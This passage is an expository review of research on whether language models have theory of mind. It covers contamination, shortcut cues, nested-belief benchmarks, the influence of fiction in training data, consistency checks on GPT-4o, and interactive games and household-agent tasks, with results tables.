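A score can overestimate a model's theory of mind if the test items or close copies were in its training data, a problem called contamination. Using new stories reduces the problem, but they often keep the old structure. De Haan and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised a false-belief test and said so. They doubt that this explains the improvement since 2023, because the models also improved on other kinds of test. Recognition can also lower a score, as may have happened when Claude mistook the flower story for the usual false-belief task.

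Hu and colleagues describe a form of contamination they call "training away". A researcher publishes a story that a model gets wrong, and the developer then trains the model on that story or similar ones. The next version passes, although it may work the same way as before. In the multiplication example, this would be like adding a row to the table after every mistake, which would keep raising the program's score without teaching it to multiply.

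Writing new stories is only a temporary solution, because researchers can use many leading models only through the developer's service, so the developer receives each new story as soon as a researcher tests it. Hu and colleagues recommend using models that anyone can download, because a downloaded copy doesn't change after a test becomes public. Trott and colleagues tested 41 such models in 2026. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that they found larger models were more sensitive to what characters in a story know. Later training on published failures can't explain this difference between fixed models, but the larger ones may have memorized more of their original training text.

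Contamination is also one reason why Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, replaced stories with a game between two models.

### Shortcuts

A model can also answer a question about a new story correctly without tracking anyone's beliefs. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. To rule this out, a researcher could add a story in which the fork starts in the bedroom.

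Another shortcut is to name the place where the object was first. This gives the right answer only when the character misses the move, so a good test also includes stories in which the character sees it. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Kim and colleagues collected in 2025 on such a test, a reworded version of a benchmark called ToMi. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three OpenAI models.

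| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became almost perfect at false beliefs and much worse at true ones, and its average score didn't change. It had probably become biased toward answering that characters held false beliefs, even when they didn't. A researcher who used only false-belief stories would have concluded that it had nearly mastered the task. GPT-4o made the opposite error, often answering as if characters knew what had really happened.

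Some of the low scores on true beliefs may come from mistakes in the benchmark. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that works out who saw what in the original ToMi stories. Its answers matched the official ones on all 550 questions that the benchmark classes as requiring theory of mind, but on only 68 percent of the other 1,448. Earlier researchers had also reported inconsistent answers in ToMi. If the reworded version contains the same errors, Kim and colleagues may have counted some correct answers as wrong.

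An average score can also hide a gap between recognising what someone believes and predicting what they will do because of it. For example, a customer in a shop might pick up a carton of milk that has gone sour. One question is whether she knows that the milk is sour, and another is whether she will pay for it or complain. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three fairly small models on a benchmark with both kinds of question. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.5 percent overall. It was right about characters' mental states 99.4 percent of the time, but about their behaviour only 28.9 percent.

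Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have given 50 percent. A score this far below chance suggests that the model made a consistent mistake, perhaps predicting what people would do if they knew everything the reader knows. When Saxena and colleagues added a reminder about the character's mental state, the model's score on behaviour rose to 63.2 percent. So it could often make the right prediction, but only with the reminder, which supplied part of the reasoning. Larger models may not have the same problem.

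Few researchers check thoroughly for shortcuts. *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* (Soubki and Rambow, 2025) surveyed 16 studies of theory of mind in language models. Almost all had checked their test items for problems a person would notice, but fewer than half had looked for patterns that only a machine might exploit. One way to look for such patterns is to remove the stories and see whether a model can still guess the answers from the questions.

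None of the studies that did check for shortcuts found that models outperformed people. Soubki and Rambow conclude that the tests with high scores are easier, probably because they allow such shortcuts. This is plausible, but with only 16 studies, other differences between the tests could be responsible. Researchers who check for shortcuts may also write harder questions, and a test that discards every item a machine can solve will produce low scores for machines.

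### Beliefs about beliefs

Shortcuts are especially common in questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. Researchers usually judge the difficulty of such a question by counting the minds it mentions. This can be misleading, as You and colleagues point out in their paper. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone move a cake and know that the others are watching, then Amy thinks that Ben thinks that Carol thinks that Dan thinks the cake is where it really is. A reader can answer this fourth-order question just by knowing where the cake is.

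The effective order, a measure by You and colleagues, is instead the number of separate events that a reader needs to distinguish. Suppose that Amy and Ben put a cake in a cupboard, Ben leaves, and Amy moves the cake to the fridge. The move determines where Amy thinks the cake is, and the original placement determines where she thinks Ben thinks it is. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" therefore has an effective order of two, equal to the number of minds it mentions. If Ben had stayed and watched, the move would determine both beliefs, and the effective order would be one.

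By this measure, many questions that look difficult are easy. In Hi-ToM, a benchmark of nested beliefs, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of four. For 85 percent of the 120, the correct answer matches either the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question.

You and colleagues also examined the test on which Street and colleagues had found GPT-4 better than adults. At the sixth level, which counts the reader as one of the minds, the average effective order was only two. In some of the stories, a single sentence states what one character thinks another believes. A language model did the classification for this test, so the figures are approximate, but they still cast doubt on the claim that GPT-4, or the adults who took the test, can follow five or six layers of belief.

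### New results on nested beliefs

HOPTOM, a later benchmark by You and colleagues, has the full effective order in every main question. In October 2026 they reported results for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table gives the four models' average percentage of correct answers. The first row includes dialogues as well as prose stories, so it is not strictly comparable with the second.

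| Condition | First order | Fourth order | Fifth order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 73.5 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 90.3 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Extended reasoning | Not reported | 60.5 | 57.9 |

GPT-6 Sol scored highest of the four models when answering immediately, but its score fell from 92 percent on first-order questions to 32.5 percent on fourth-order questions. The models improved greatly with extended reasoning, so their immediate answers understate what they can do.

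People found the questions even harder. In a small pilot with three stories, they answered a third of the main questions correctly overall, and about 9 percent of the fourth- and fifth-order ones. The comparison doesn't show that models are better at theory of mind, because the models had access to the full text while people weren't allowed to reread the stories. Healthy adults can fail these questions, probably in large part because they can't remember who saw what.

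Some of the models' errors may also come from failing to remember or keep track of events in the stories. The first-order questions are about only one person's belief, like the Sally-Anne question, yet the models got about a quarter of them wrong when answering immediately. The stories contain many changes, lies and misunderstandings, which are hard to keep track of even without nested beliefs.

To reduce this burden, You and colleagues had each model list who saw or heard what in the story, and who knew about it. An ordinary program then worked out the answers from the list. With extended reasoning, accuracy rose from 60.5 to 83.2 percent at fourth order and from 57.9 to 85.8 percent at fifth. Many of the models' mistakes therefore seem to arise when they combine the facts. The models also made some mistakes in the lists. On a sample of 90 questions, the program answered 73 percent correctly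 from the models' lists and all of them from correct lists.

The study by You and colleagues also provides some evidence about how models compute their answers. They looked inside two models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On fourth-order questions, 75 percent of Gemma's wrong answers and 50 percent of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter question. For example, a model might say where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, leaving out Carol and Dan.

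The researchers then blocked the models from using particular paragraphs. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that settled the full question made its answer at least 160,000 times less probable. When it had mistakenly answered a shorter question, the paragraph that settled that question usually mattered most. So the correct answers depended on the relevant event, as they should if the model was following the chain of beliefs. Many of the wrong answers came from stopping too early. People may do something similar. Wilson and colleagues found in 2023 that people could answer some nested questions by following only part of the chain, and did much worse when this no longer worked.

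Whether memory and bookkeeping should count depends on the purpose of the test. Developmental psychologists have found that some young children who fail a standard theory of mind task succeed on a simpler version, which suggests that the standard task underestimated them. Hu and colleagues would similarly minimize other demands when testing whether a model can reason about beliefs. But they accept that a harder test may be appropriate if a company wants to use a model where a misunderstanding could harm someone. A model that understands beliefs but loses track of the conversation can still give a user bad advice.

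## Knowledge of stories and knowledge of minds

Someone who has read enough stories knows that when a character puts something away and leaves the room, and another character moves it, the first will usually come back and look in the wrong place. A reader can predict this from the plot without working out what anyone believes. Most theory of mind tests for language models are short stories, and models are trained on a great deal of fiction, so a model may score well only because it has learned how stories about mistaken characters go.

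Many comedies and thrillers depend on a character who doesn't know what the audience knows. A model could learn this general pattern from them even if it had never seen the test, which makes this problem different from contamination.

The story explanation and theory of mind predict the same answer to the Sally-Anne question. Their predictions differ when the plot looks familiar but nobody is mistaken. Suppose David puts some wine in the garage, watches Marta move it to the fridge, and then goes out for snacks. A model with theory of mind should predict that he will look for the wine in the fridge, but a model that relies on the plot may predict the garage, because the story has the usual two characters, two places and an absence. Words that often appear in stories about mistakes should also easily change such a model's answers, and its answers should be less accurate when events take an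 unusual course.

Unusual stories seem to be harder for language models. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) describes a program that generates stories about people wandering between rooms, along with questions about where one person thinks another is. GPT-4 answered 75 percent of these questions correctly and DeepSeek's R1 87 percent, while both got 100 percent on Sally-Anne stories of the same length. But the two kinds of story differ in other ways, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the gap.

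### The word "thinks"

The closest test of the story explanation is *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026). The researchers gave 17 downloadable models 12 stories like the one about David and Marta, each in 16 versions. In half the versions, the character saw the move. The text broke off after either "thinks the wine is in the" or "goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers checked to which of the two places the model gave the higher probability as the next word.

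The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four sizes of OLMo 2, in billions of parameters, before any training to follow instructions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data and found none of the test stories.

| Character's belief | Ending | 1 | 7 | 13 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | "goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| False | "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
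| True | "goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| True | "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model seemed very good at false beliefs, but it also chose the old location in 81 percent of the stories where the character had seen the move. It seems to have treated "thinks" as a sign that the character was wrong. The largest model did better with "goes to get", scoring 83 and 75 percent on the two kinds of story. Always giving the same answer couldn't produce both scores, so the model must have used some information about what the character saw. Across all 17 models, larger ones did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones.

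Ordinary usage may explain the effect of "thinks". Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" is usually unsure whether Bo went, or knows that he didn't. If they knew Bo had gone, they would normally say "knows". To check whether this association affects the answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues recorded how the internal activity of one OLMo 2 model differed between the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of some stories. They then added that difference while the model was processing other stories. When a story ended with "goes to get", adding the difference made the model more accurate about false beliefs and less accurate about true ones.

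People react to "thinks" in the same way. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 models with 613 people, who had each read one of these stories. The word made people more likely to choose the old location, by about as much as it did for the average model. A bias towards false beliefs after "thinks" therefore doesn't prove that a reader lacks theory of mind. But people were much better than any model at distinguishing characters who had seen the move from characters who hadn't. They answered 83 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 74.5 percent for the best models. Trott and colleagues conclude that patterns in text could explain people's reaction to "thinks", but not their full sensitivity to beliefs.

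Both teams left out the leading commercial models and did not let the models they tested reason in writing, so current systems may depend much less on this word.

### Acted scenes and written ones

Other biases may arise because researchers have turned acted scenes into text. In the original Sally-Anne test, children watched puppets, and much of what they saw didn't matter. In a written story, the writer chooses each detail, and readers tend to assume there was a reason for it. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the story about the transparent bag, adding that Sam can't smell or taste what is inside. Nobody would notice this in a puppet show, but in writing it suggests that Sam must rely on the label, even though she can see the popcorn.

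Single words can also give hints. One of the altered stories that Shapira, Levy and colleagues used in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) concerns a hard drive that contains only audio files. "Yet, confusingly", its label says "video files". A newly hired engineer finds the drive. Her boss tells her that it contains audio and to ignore the label, which she then reads. According to the benchmark, she will believe her boss. But Hu and colleagues point out that "yet" and "confusingly" lead the reader to expect that someone will be confused, before the engineer appears. A model that answers "video" may have followed this hint.

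In the standard version of the test, the same kind of hint points to the right answer. Kosinski's story about the bag of popcorn also introduces the misleading label with "yet", and the character really is misled. Predicting confusion after such words could therefore explain both the high scores on standard stories and the failures on altered ones. Researchers could test this by deleting the hints and seeing whether the answers change.

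Readers may also find true-belief stories odd. If David watches Marta move the wine, there is little reason to ask where he thinks it is. Adults do slightly worse on these stories than on false-belief ones, but the difference is far smaller than in models.

### Novels in the training data

Some models were trained on novels. The journalist Alex Reisner found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction (cited in Roland and So, *Generative AI & Fictionality*, 2026). Some models have also memorised long stretches of famous novels. For Llama 3 70B, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports an extraction rate of 37 percent for *A Game of Thrones*, but only 0.35 percent for *A Little Life*.

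To find out what novels contribute, Roland and So trained two copies of BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. One copy was trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. On Wikipedia articles outside both training sets, the Wikipedia-only copy predicted 65 percent of hidden words correctly and the mixed copy 63 percent. But the mixed copy was consistently better on a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "them", "know", "want", "could", "say" and "asks". The list also included the pound and euro signs, which are harder to connect with characters' minds. On novels outside the training sets, the mixed copy predicted 66 percent of hidden words correctly and the Wikipedia-only copy 54 percent.

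The two copies also generated different text. The Wikipedia copy produced sentences about elections, nests and hockey leagues. About half of the mixed copy's 50 samples contained dialogue, and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions. Roland and So conclude that BERT learned from novels how to represent people who perceive, judge and form intentions.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. A model can predict "know" because it often follows "you" in conversation, without being able to tell who knows what. Roland and So gave neither copy a theory of mind test. Wikipedia also contains little conversation, so training on interviews or online forums might have improved predictions of the same words. The experiments on human readers had a similar flaw when they compared novels with nonfiction that wasn't about people. BERT is also a poor guide to current models. The 13-billion-parameter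 version of OLMo 2, a modest model by current standards, was trained on about 5 trillion words and word fragments, more than a thousand times as much text as either copy of BERT. That much text could include plenty of talk about beliefs and desires outside novels.

*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), a Norwegian study, gives another reason not to assume that fiction is especially valuable training data. Adding fiction books lowered average performance by 1.4 percent, while adding nonfiction books raised it by 3.2 percent. But fiction did make the model's writing more varied, and theory of mind could have improved even though the average across many tasks fell.

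### Reading comprehension

A model must understand a story to answer questions about the characters' beliefs, so theory of mind tests may partly measure reading comprehension, much as the Eyes Test partly measures vocabulary in people. If the tests measured little else, scores for reading and theory of mind should rise together as models improve.

Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, looked for this in 11 small models that Meta, Microsoft and Mistral released in 2023 and 2024. A typical reading question was which room a stethoscope was in at the start of a story. In one false-belief question, much like the one about sour milk, Emily puts a jar of peanut butter in her shopping cart without knowing that it contains a deadly allergen, and the model has to say whether she will pay for it or report it. Each question had two possible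 answers, and the score was the probability the model gave to the correct one, so guessing would average 0.5.

Reading scores improved over successive versions in all three companies' series, but false-belief scores did not improve consistently. They fell in Meta's series and rose in Mistral's, and every model averaged below 0.6. Training models to follow instructions also widened the gap between the two scores. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, it raised the reading score from 0.56 to 0.85 and lowered the score on questions like the one about Emily from 0.34 to 0.22.

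So these false-belief questions measure something besides reading comprehension, at least in small models. The evidence is limited because the test had only 20 reading questions and the models had to answer immediately with a single letter.

The story explanation doesn't obviously fit these results either. A model that predicted from a pattern of mistaken characters would say that Emily pays. Llama 3 usually predicted that she would report the jar, as if she knew about the allergen. It may have followed a different storytelling convention, since a writer who mentions a deadly allergen usually has someone discover it. That is speculation, but it shows how flexible the story explanation can be. If any error can be attributed to some plot, the explanation makes no predictions, so its supporters need to specify the plot in advance.

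Getachew and Saparov found a similar gap in newer models, including GPT-5.4. They asked two kinds of question about the same 100-event stories. The first was like "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The second was where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her, which has the same answer but doesn't mention beliefs. Every model did better on the second kind, but its wording identifies the meeting that matters. To answer the first kind, a model has to work out which meeting matters, which is much of what theory of mind requires here.

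### Events before beliefs

If a model works out beliefs from events, it should learn to track events before it learns to infer beliefs. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested copies of models saved at different points during training. They used the stories about David and Marta and added questions about where the object was at the start and end, and who put it in each place.

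Neither size nor the amount of training text was enough on its own for a model to succeed on the belief questions. The Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion words and word fragments, stayed at chance even at 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model also failed, although it was trained on more than ten times as much text. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in training.

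In the 13-billion version, answers about events generally improved earlier than answers about beliefs and reached a higher level, as one would expect if the model used events to work out beliefs. But some of its answers were inconsistent. It could answer that Marta had moved the wine to the fridge, yet favour the garage when the text continued "Marta thinks the wine is in the". It favoured the garage more strongly when David held a false belief, as if the model had also attributed his mistake to her. It also tended to name Marta when asked who had originally put the wine in the garage.

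The mistake about Marta is especially hard to explain if the model was reasoning from what each character saw, because she moved the wine herself. It is easier to explain if the model had learned that stories like this contain a mistaken character and that "thinks" points to the mistake. However, later training made the model noticeably better at false-belief stories that ended without "thinks", where it couldn't rely on that word. This gives some support to the view that it was reasoning from what the characters saw. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities instead of one ability to reason about minds.

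### People learn from language too

Even if models learned everything they know about minds from stories, that knowledge could be correct. A medical student can learn the symptoms of malaria from a textbook and then recognise the disease in a patient. Fictional characters mostly act on what they believe, as real people do, or readers couldn't follow the plot.

People also seem to learn about minds partly from language. Hu and colleagues cite studies that link children's theory of mind to hearing words such as "know" and "believe", and some training studies suggest that language helps improve it. But the models in Trott and colleagues' study were trained on far more text than anyone encounters in a lifetime, and they were still less sensitive to beliefs than people were. People may get the rest of their understanding from dealing with others, from seeing and acting in the world, or from abilities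 they are born with.

Stories are a less reliable guide to how often people are mistaken, because writers favor misunderstandings. A model could therefore learn correctly from fiction that people act on their beliefs, but also learn to expect false beliefs too often. Kouwenhoven and colleagues likewise argue that learned story patterns may interfere with genuine reasoning about minds rather than replace it.

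### What would separate the explanations

The simplest test is to count a success only if a model gets every version of a story right, whatever the character sees and however the question is worded. This rules out only reliance on plots that the researchers thought of, so they would also need stories with unfamiliar structures.

Researchers could also change the training data. Hu and colleagues suggest training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe", and Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest leaving out stories that resemble the Sally-Anne test. If a model trained without such stories still handled true and false beliefs, it couldn't have relied on their plot. A failure would be harder to interpret, because removing the stories might also remove the examples from which the model would have learned how beliefs work.

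A third approach is to make the model act on what others know. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a text game in which characters move objects between containers and enter and leave a room. At the end, a teammate may have to name the contents of one container to win a point. The player can tell the teammate the answer, but this carries a half-point penalty, so it is worthwhile only if the teammate would otherwise be wrong. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while some recent ones matched the ten people who played.

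Ackerman then complicated the game in two ways. Adding irrelevant events had no consistent effect on the successful models' scores, but adding changes in what characters knew generally lowered them. One would expect this if the models were tracking the characters' beliefs, and familiarity with the plot doesn't readily explain it.

The same models failed when they had to notice their own ignorance, for instance after leaving a room where others stayed. Stories usually describe other people's mistakes, which might explain the difference. But the task was also harder because the model had to allow for a change that the text never mentioned. Several recent models did as well as people on this task too when they could reason in writing first.

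## Consistent and usable models of other minds

If we know that a colleague dislikes tea and believes the nearest kitchen has nothing else, we can predict that she will go to the kitchen upstairs. If we instead know what she believes is in each kitchen and see her go upstairs, we can infer that she dislikes tea. Both inferences rely on the same assumptions about how beliefs and desires lead to actions, which would work equally well for choices of films or trains.

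Under a stricter definition than most tests use, theory of mind is a causal model of other minds. A system with such a model should give consistent answers across settings, and the actions it predicts from mental states should agree with the mental states it infers from actions. To be useful, the model should also guide the system's own actions. A test with one question per story does not check any of these properties.

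### Fruit and films

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) looked for such a causal model in OpenAI's GPT-4o. In their first setting, a man called Jason stands in the corner of a room beside a closed box. A covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The researchers wrote out all 243 combinations of his beliefs, his preferences and the containers' actual contents. For each one, they asked GPT-4o which container he would open and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

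They compared these answers with those of several simple programs. One program worked out Jason's best choice from his beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking, and the others ignored one or more of these. GPT-4o agreed best with the full program. This is some evidence that it combined beliefs and desires sensibly. But the setting is easy, because the full program chooses the box in 85 percent of cases. GPT-4o agreed less with a program that always chose the box than with the full program, so it must have got some of the harder cases right.

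The second setting has the same logic, with film genres in place of fruit and waiting in place of walking. A visitor to a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. GPT-4o's answers again agreed best with the full program, though less closely than in the first setting. If one set of principles had produced its answers in both settings, each answer about fruit should have predicted the matching answer about films. The table shows how well the fruit answers predicted the film answers.

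| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between settings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Belief, from action and desire | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desire, from action and belief | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Belief and desire, from action | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

The model's inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well between the settings, but its inferences about desires hardly did. Some difference is reasonable, since waiting an extra 85 minutes is a greater burden than walking 50 steps, but this doesn't easily explain a correlation as low as 0.18.

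Muchovej and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's answers agreed in both directions, using Bayes' rule:

P(desire | action) = P(action | desire) × P(desire) / P(action)

Suppose Jason believes that the box holds only apples and the basket only oranges, and GPT-4o gives a probability of 0.9 that he will walk to the basket if he dislikes apples and 0.1 if he likes both fruits. (These figures are invented.) If the two desires are equally likely beforehand, seeing him walk to the basket should make it 90 percent probable that he dislikes apples. If GPT-4o put that probability at 50 percent when asked directly, its answers couldn't come from the same causal model.

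A system might have a causal model without following Bayes' rule, so the researchers added an easier check. They added the mental state that GPT-4o had inferred from an action to the story and tested whether GPT-4o then predicted that action. GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect agreement on both checks in both settings. The checks are fair in one respect, because they compare GPT-4o's answers only with each other, so a system with a very unhuman theory of mind could pass. But people contradict themselves too, and without human results we don't know how close to perfect agreement they would come.

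The study tested only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which answered without first reasoning in writing. It shows that a model can make human-like predictions in one setting without a consistent theory behind them, but it doesn't show that language models in general lack such a theory. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to fail too, because earlier research found that models struggle to recover causal models from statistical patterns. Reasoning models have since done much better on altered false-belief stories, so the same checks are worth running on them.

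### Rock, paper, scissors

A model could predict other people's behaviour and then ignore its predictions when choosing what to do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. We usually take for granted that a person who has the first will also use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls the difference between the two in language models the "knowing-doing gap". (Persuasion requires something more, a plan for changing what the other agent believes.)

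Riemer and colleagues measured literal theory of mind by the percentage of correct predictions, and functional theory of mind by regret:

regret = Σ (r\*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r\*ₜ is the reward in round t for the best possible play against this partner, rₜ is the reward the model received, and the sum runs over all rounds. A regret of zero means the model couldn't have done better.

In the simplest experiment, a model played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, paper is always the best response and earns 1 point a round. A player that chooses at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 per round. The third column shows what each player's regret would have been if it had always played the move that beats the one it predicted.

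| Player | Correct predictions (%) | Regret per round, following its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8 | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 63.7 | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Meta's Llama 2 was wrong in 3.2 percent of its predictions. Replying to a wrong prediction leads to a tie or a loss, which scores on average 1.5 points less than a win. If Llama 2 had followed its predictions, it would have lost about 0.048 points a round this way and finished with about 95 points out of 100. It actually finished with about 3. In early experiments, Riemer and colleagues saw such models play the three moves about equally often. That is a good defence against an unknown opponent, because nobody can exploit it, but it gives up almost all the points available against someone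 who always plays rock.

The reasoning model in the last row had the opposite problem. It responded slightly better than the simple learning program, but when asked to predict the partner's move, it was wrong more than a third of the time. It also played less well against harder partners. Against one whose moves depended on its own earlier moves, it lost 0.906 points a round, little better than playing at random.

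### Theory of mind or decision-making

A player can know exactly what its partner will do and still respond badly because it has misread the rules or lost track of a long transcript, which would be a failure of decision-making rather than theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues' controls support this objection. When they told Llama 3 70B the partner's actual next move, leaving it nothing to predict, its regret was still 0.238 per round. The simple learning program did better, at 0.083, although it had to learn the rewards and the partner's habits by playing. Llama 3's regret fell to 0.103 when the researchers told it to maximise its reward and left out the table of rewards, so much of the difficulty seems to have been in using a long prompt.

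Good play is ambiguous too, because it doesn't always require a notion of beliefs or desires. The learning program has no such notion. It predicts moves by counting how often they have occurred, which is enough against a partner that always plays rock. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they use "theory of mind" to describe what a system can do, however it does it. If theory of mind means attributing mental states, as it has since Premack and Woodruff, then low regret in this game is not enough to show it.

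Question-and-answer tests have the same problem, because they also mix theory of mind with other reasoning. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides mentalizing into two steps. The first is deciding whether to think about other minds and how many layers of belief to consider. The second is reasoning correctly about those beliefs. Wagner and colleagues asked models how many layers each question in two difficult benchmarks required. The wording of the questions already indicated what the first step required, and GPT-4o's answers were nearly perfect. Its mistakes on the benchmarks therefore probably came from the second step, which Wagner and colleagues regard as a logic problem.

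In ordinary conversation, people aren't told when to consider what someone else knows. Interactive tests are more realistic in this respect, although they also require decisions. They are most informative when the right decision depends on what a partner knows, and when researchers check that the same players succeed when they all have full information.

### Choosing the same word

Rocca and colleagues designed a game in which the right choice depends on the partner's knowledge. Two copies of a model each receive the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". One plays a tailor and the other a surgeon. They win if they choose the same word, but they can't communicate. They therefore need a Schelling point, an option that each chooses because it expects the other to choose it. Both players learn from the prompt who knows whose profession.

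| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | "Stitches" | It fits both professions |
| Only the tailor | "Scalpel" | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring |
| Neither player | "Bicycle" | It fits neither profession |

When both players know each other's professions, a model can find "stitches" by word association. When only the tailor knows, he has to ignore the word that fits his own job because the surgeon knows nothing about him. The surgeon has to expect this. Each of the 14 models played 90 games, covering ten pairs of professions, the three states of knowledge and three versions of the prompt.

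Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in almost every game in which at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither knew, it did poorly unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models, which were smaller, agreed on the expected word in only 20 to 30 percent of games when one player knew. When neither knew, they did so in 10 to 30 percent of games with the extra instruction and almost never without it. Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word in about 6 percent of games.

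When only the tailor knew, the usual mistake was that the tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches", as if the surgeon knew about him. When neither knew, at least one player usually chose the word for its own profession. In many of the lost games, the model's written reasoning correctly described who knew what, but the model still chose the wrong word. So although these mistakes look like failures to separate one's own knowledge from someone else's, the objection about decision-making applies here too.

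We can't judge these scores until humans have played the game. If neither player knows the other's profession, the surgeon could notice that "fabric" and "stitches" suggest a tailor, while the tailor could notice that "scalpel" and "stitches" suggest a surgeon. Both might then sensibly choose "stitches", which the scoring doesn't count as the expected answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the players, also wrote the scenarios and graded the models' reasoning, which may have favoured it. Rocca and colleagues call the study a pilot and plan to add more scenarios and human pairs.

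### Household tasks

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can act on what their teammates know. Two or more agents, all run by the same model, have to move objects or open and close furniture in a simulated house. Each agent has some private information, can enter only certain rooms and can send only a few messages.

In one task, three agents had to put a picture frame on a particular kitchen cabinet, and each could send one message. One agent knew which cabinet it was but wasn't allowed into the kitchen. It spent 15 turns on other jobs before telling anyone. By then a teammate had guessed the wrong cabinet and sent the third agent there with the frame.

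At the end of each task, the researchers also asked each agent what its teammates knew, such as whether another agent thought the fridge was open. They ran each task three times with each of seven models. Half of the benchmark's 300 tasks are classed as hard, and among the hard tasks each model attempted, none was completed in all three runs. The models answered 45 percent of the belief questions on these tasks correctly, but that figure is an average over single runs, so it isn't directly comparable with the three-run result. The table gives single-run percentages for both.

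| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard belief questions | Hard tasks completed | Hard belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Average of all seven | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

On the hard tasks, the models were much better at reporting beliefs than at acting on them. On the standard tasks, they did equally well at both on average, and both Gemini models did better at completing tasks than at answering belief questions.

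The way Juneja and colleagues made the hard tasks may explain much of this. A program wrote new tasks after seeing examples. Leading models had failed to complete nine in ten of the examples used for the hard set, compared with eight in ten for the standard set. This makes the tasks harder to complete, but it does not necessarily make the belief questions harder to answer. The models did more than twice as well on the belief questions in the hard set as on those in the standard set. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how the tasks were chosen. The published percentages and margins of error also fit about 40 tasks in each set, not 150, so small differences between models mean little.

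The benchmark does include the control needed to answer the objection about decision-making. Before accepting a task, the developers gave every agent all the private information and rejected the task if the agents still failed. Without this step, 51 percent of the tasks would have been physically impossible. So the failures aren't simply due to trouble moving around or opening a fridge. But agents with all the information also don't have to decide whom to message, so the control can't separate theory of mind from planning how to use a few messages.

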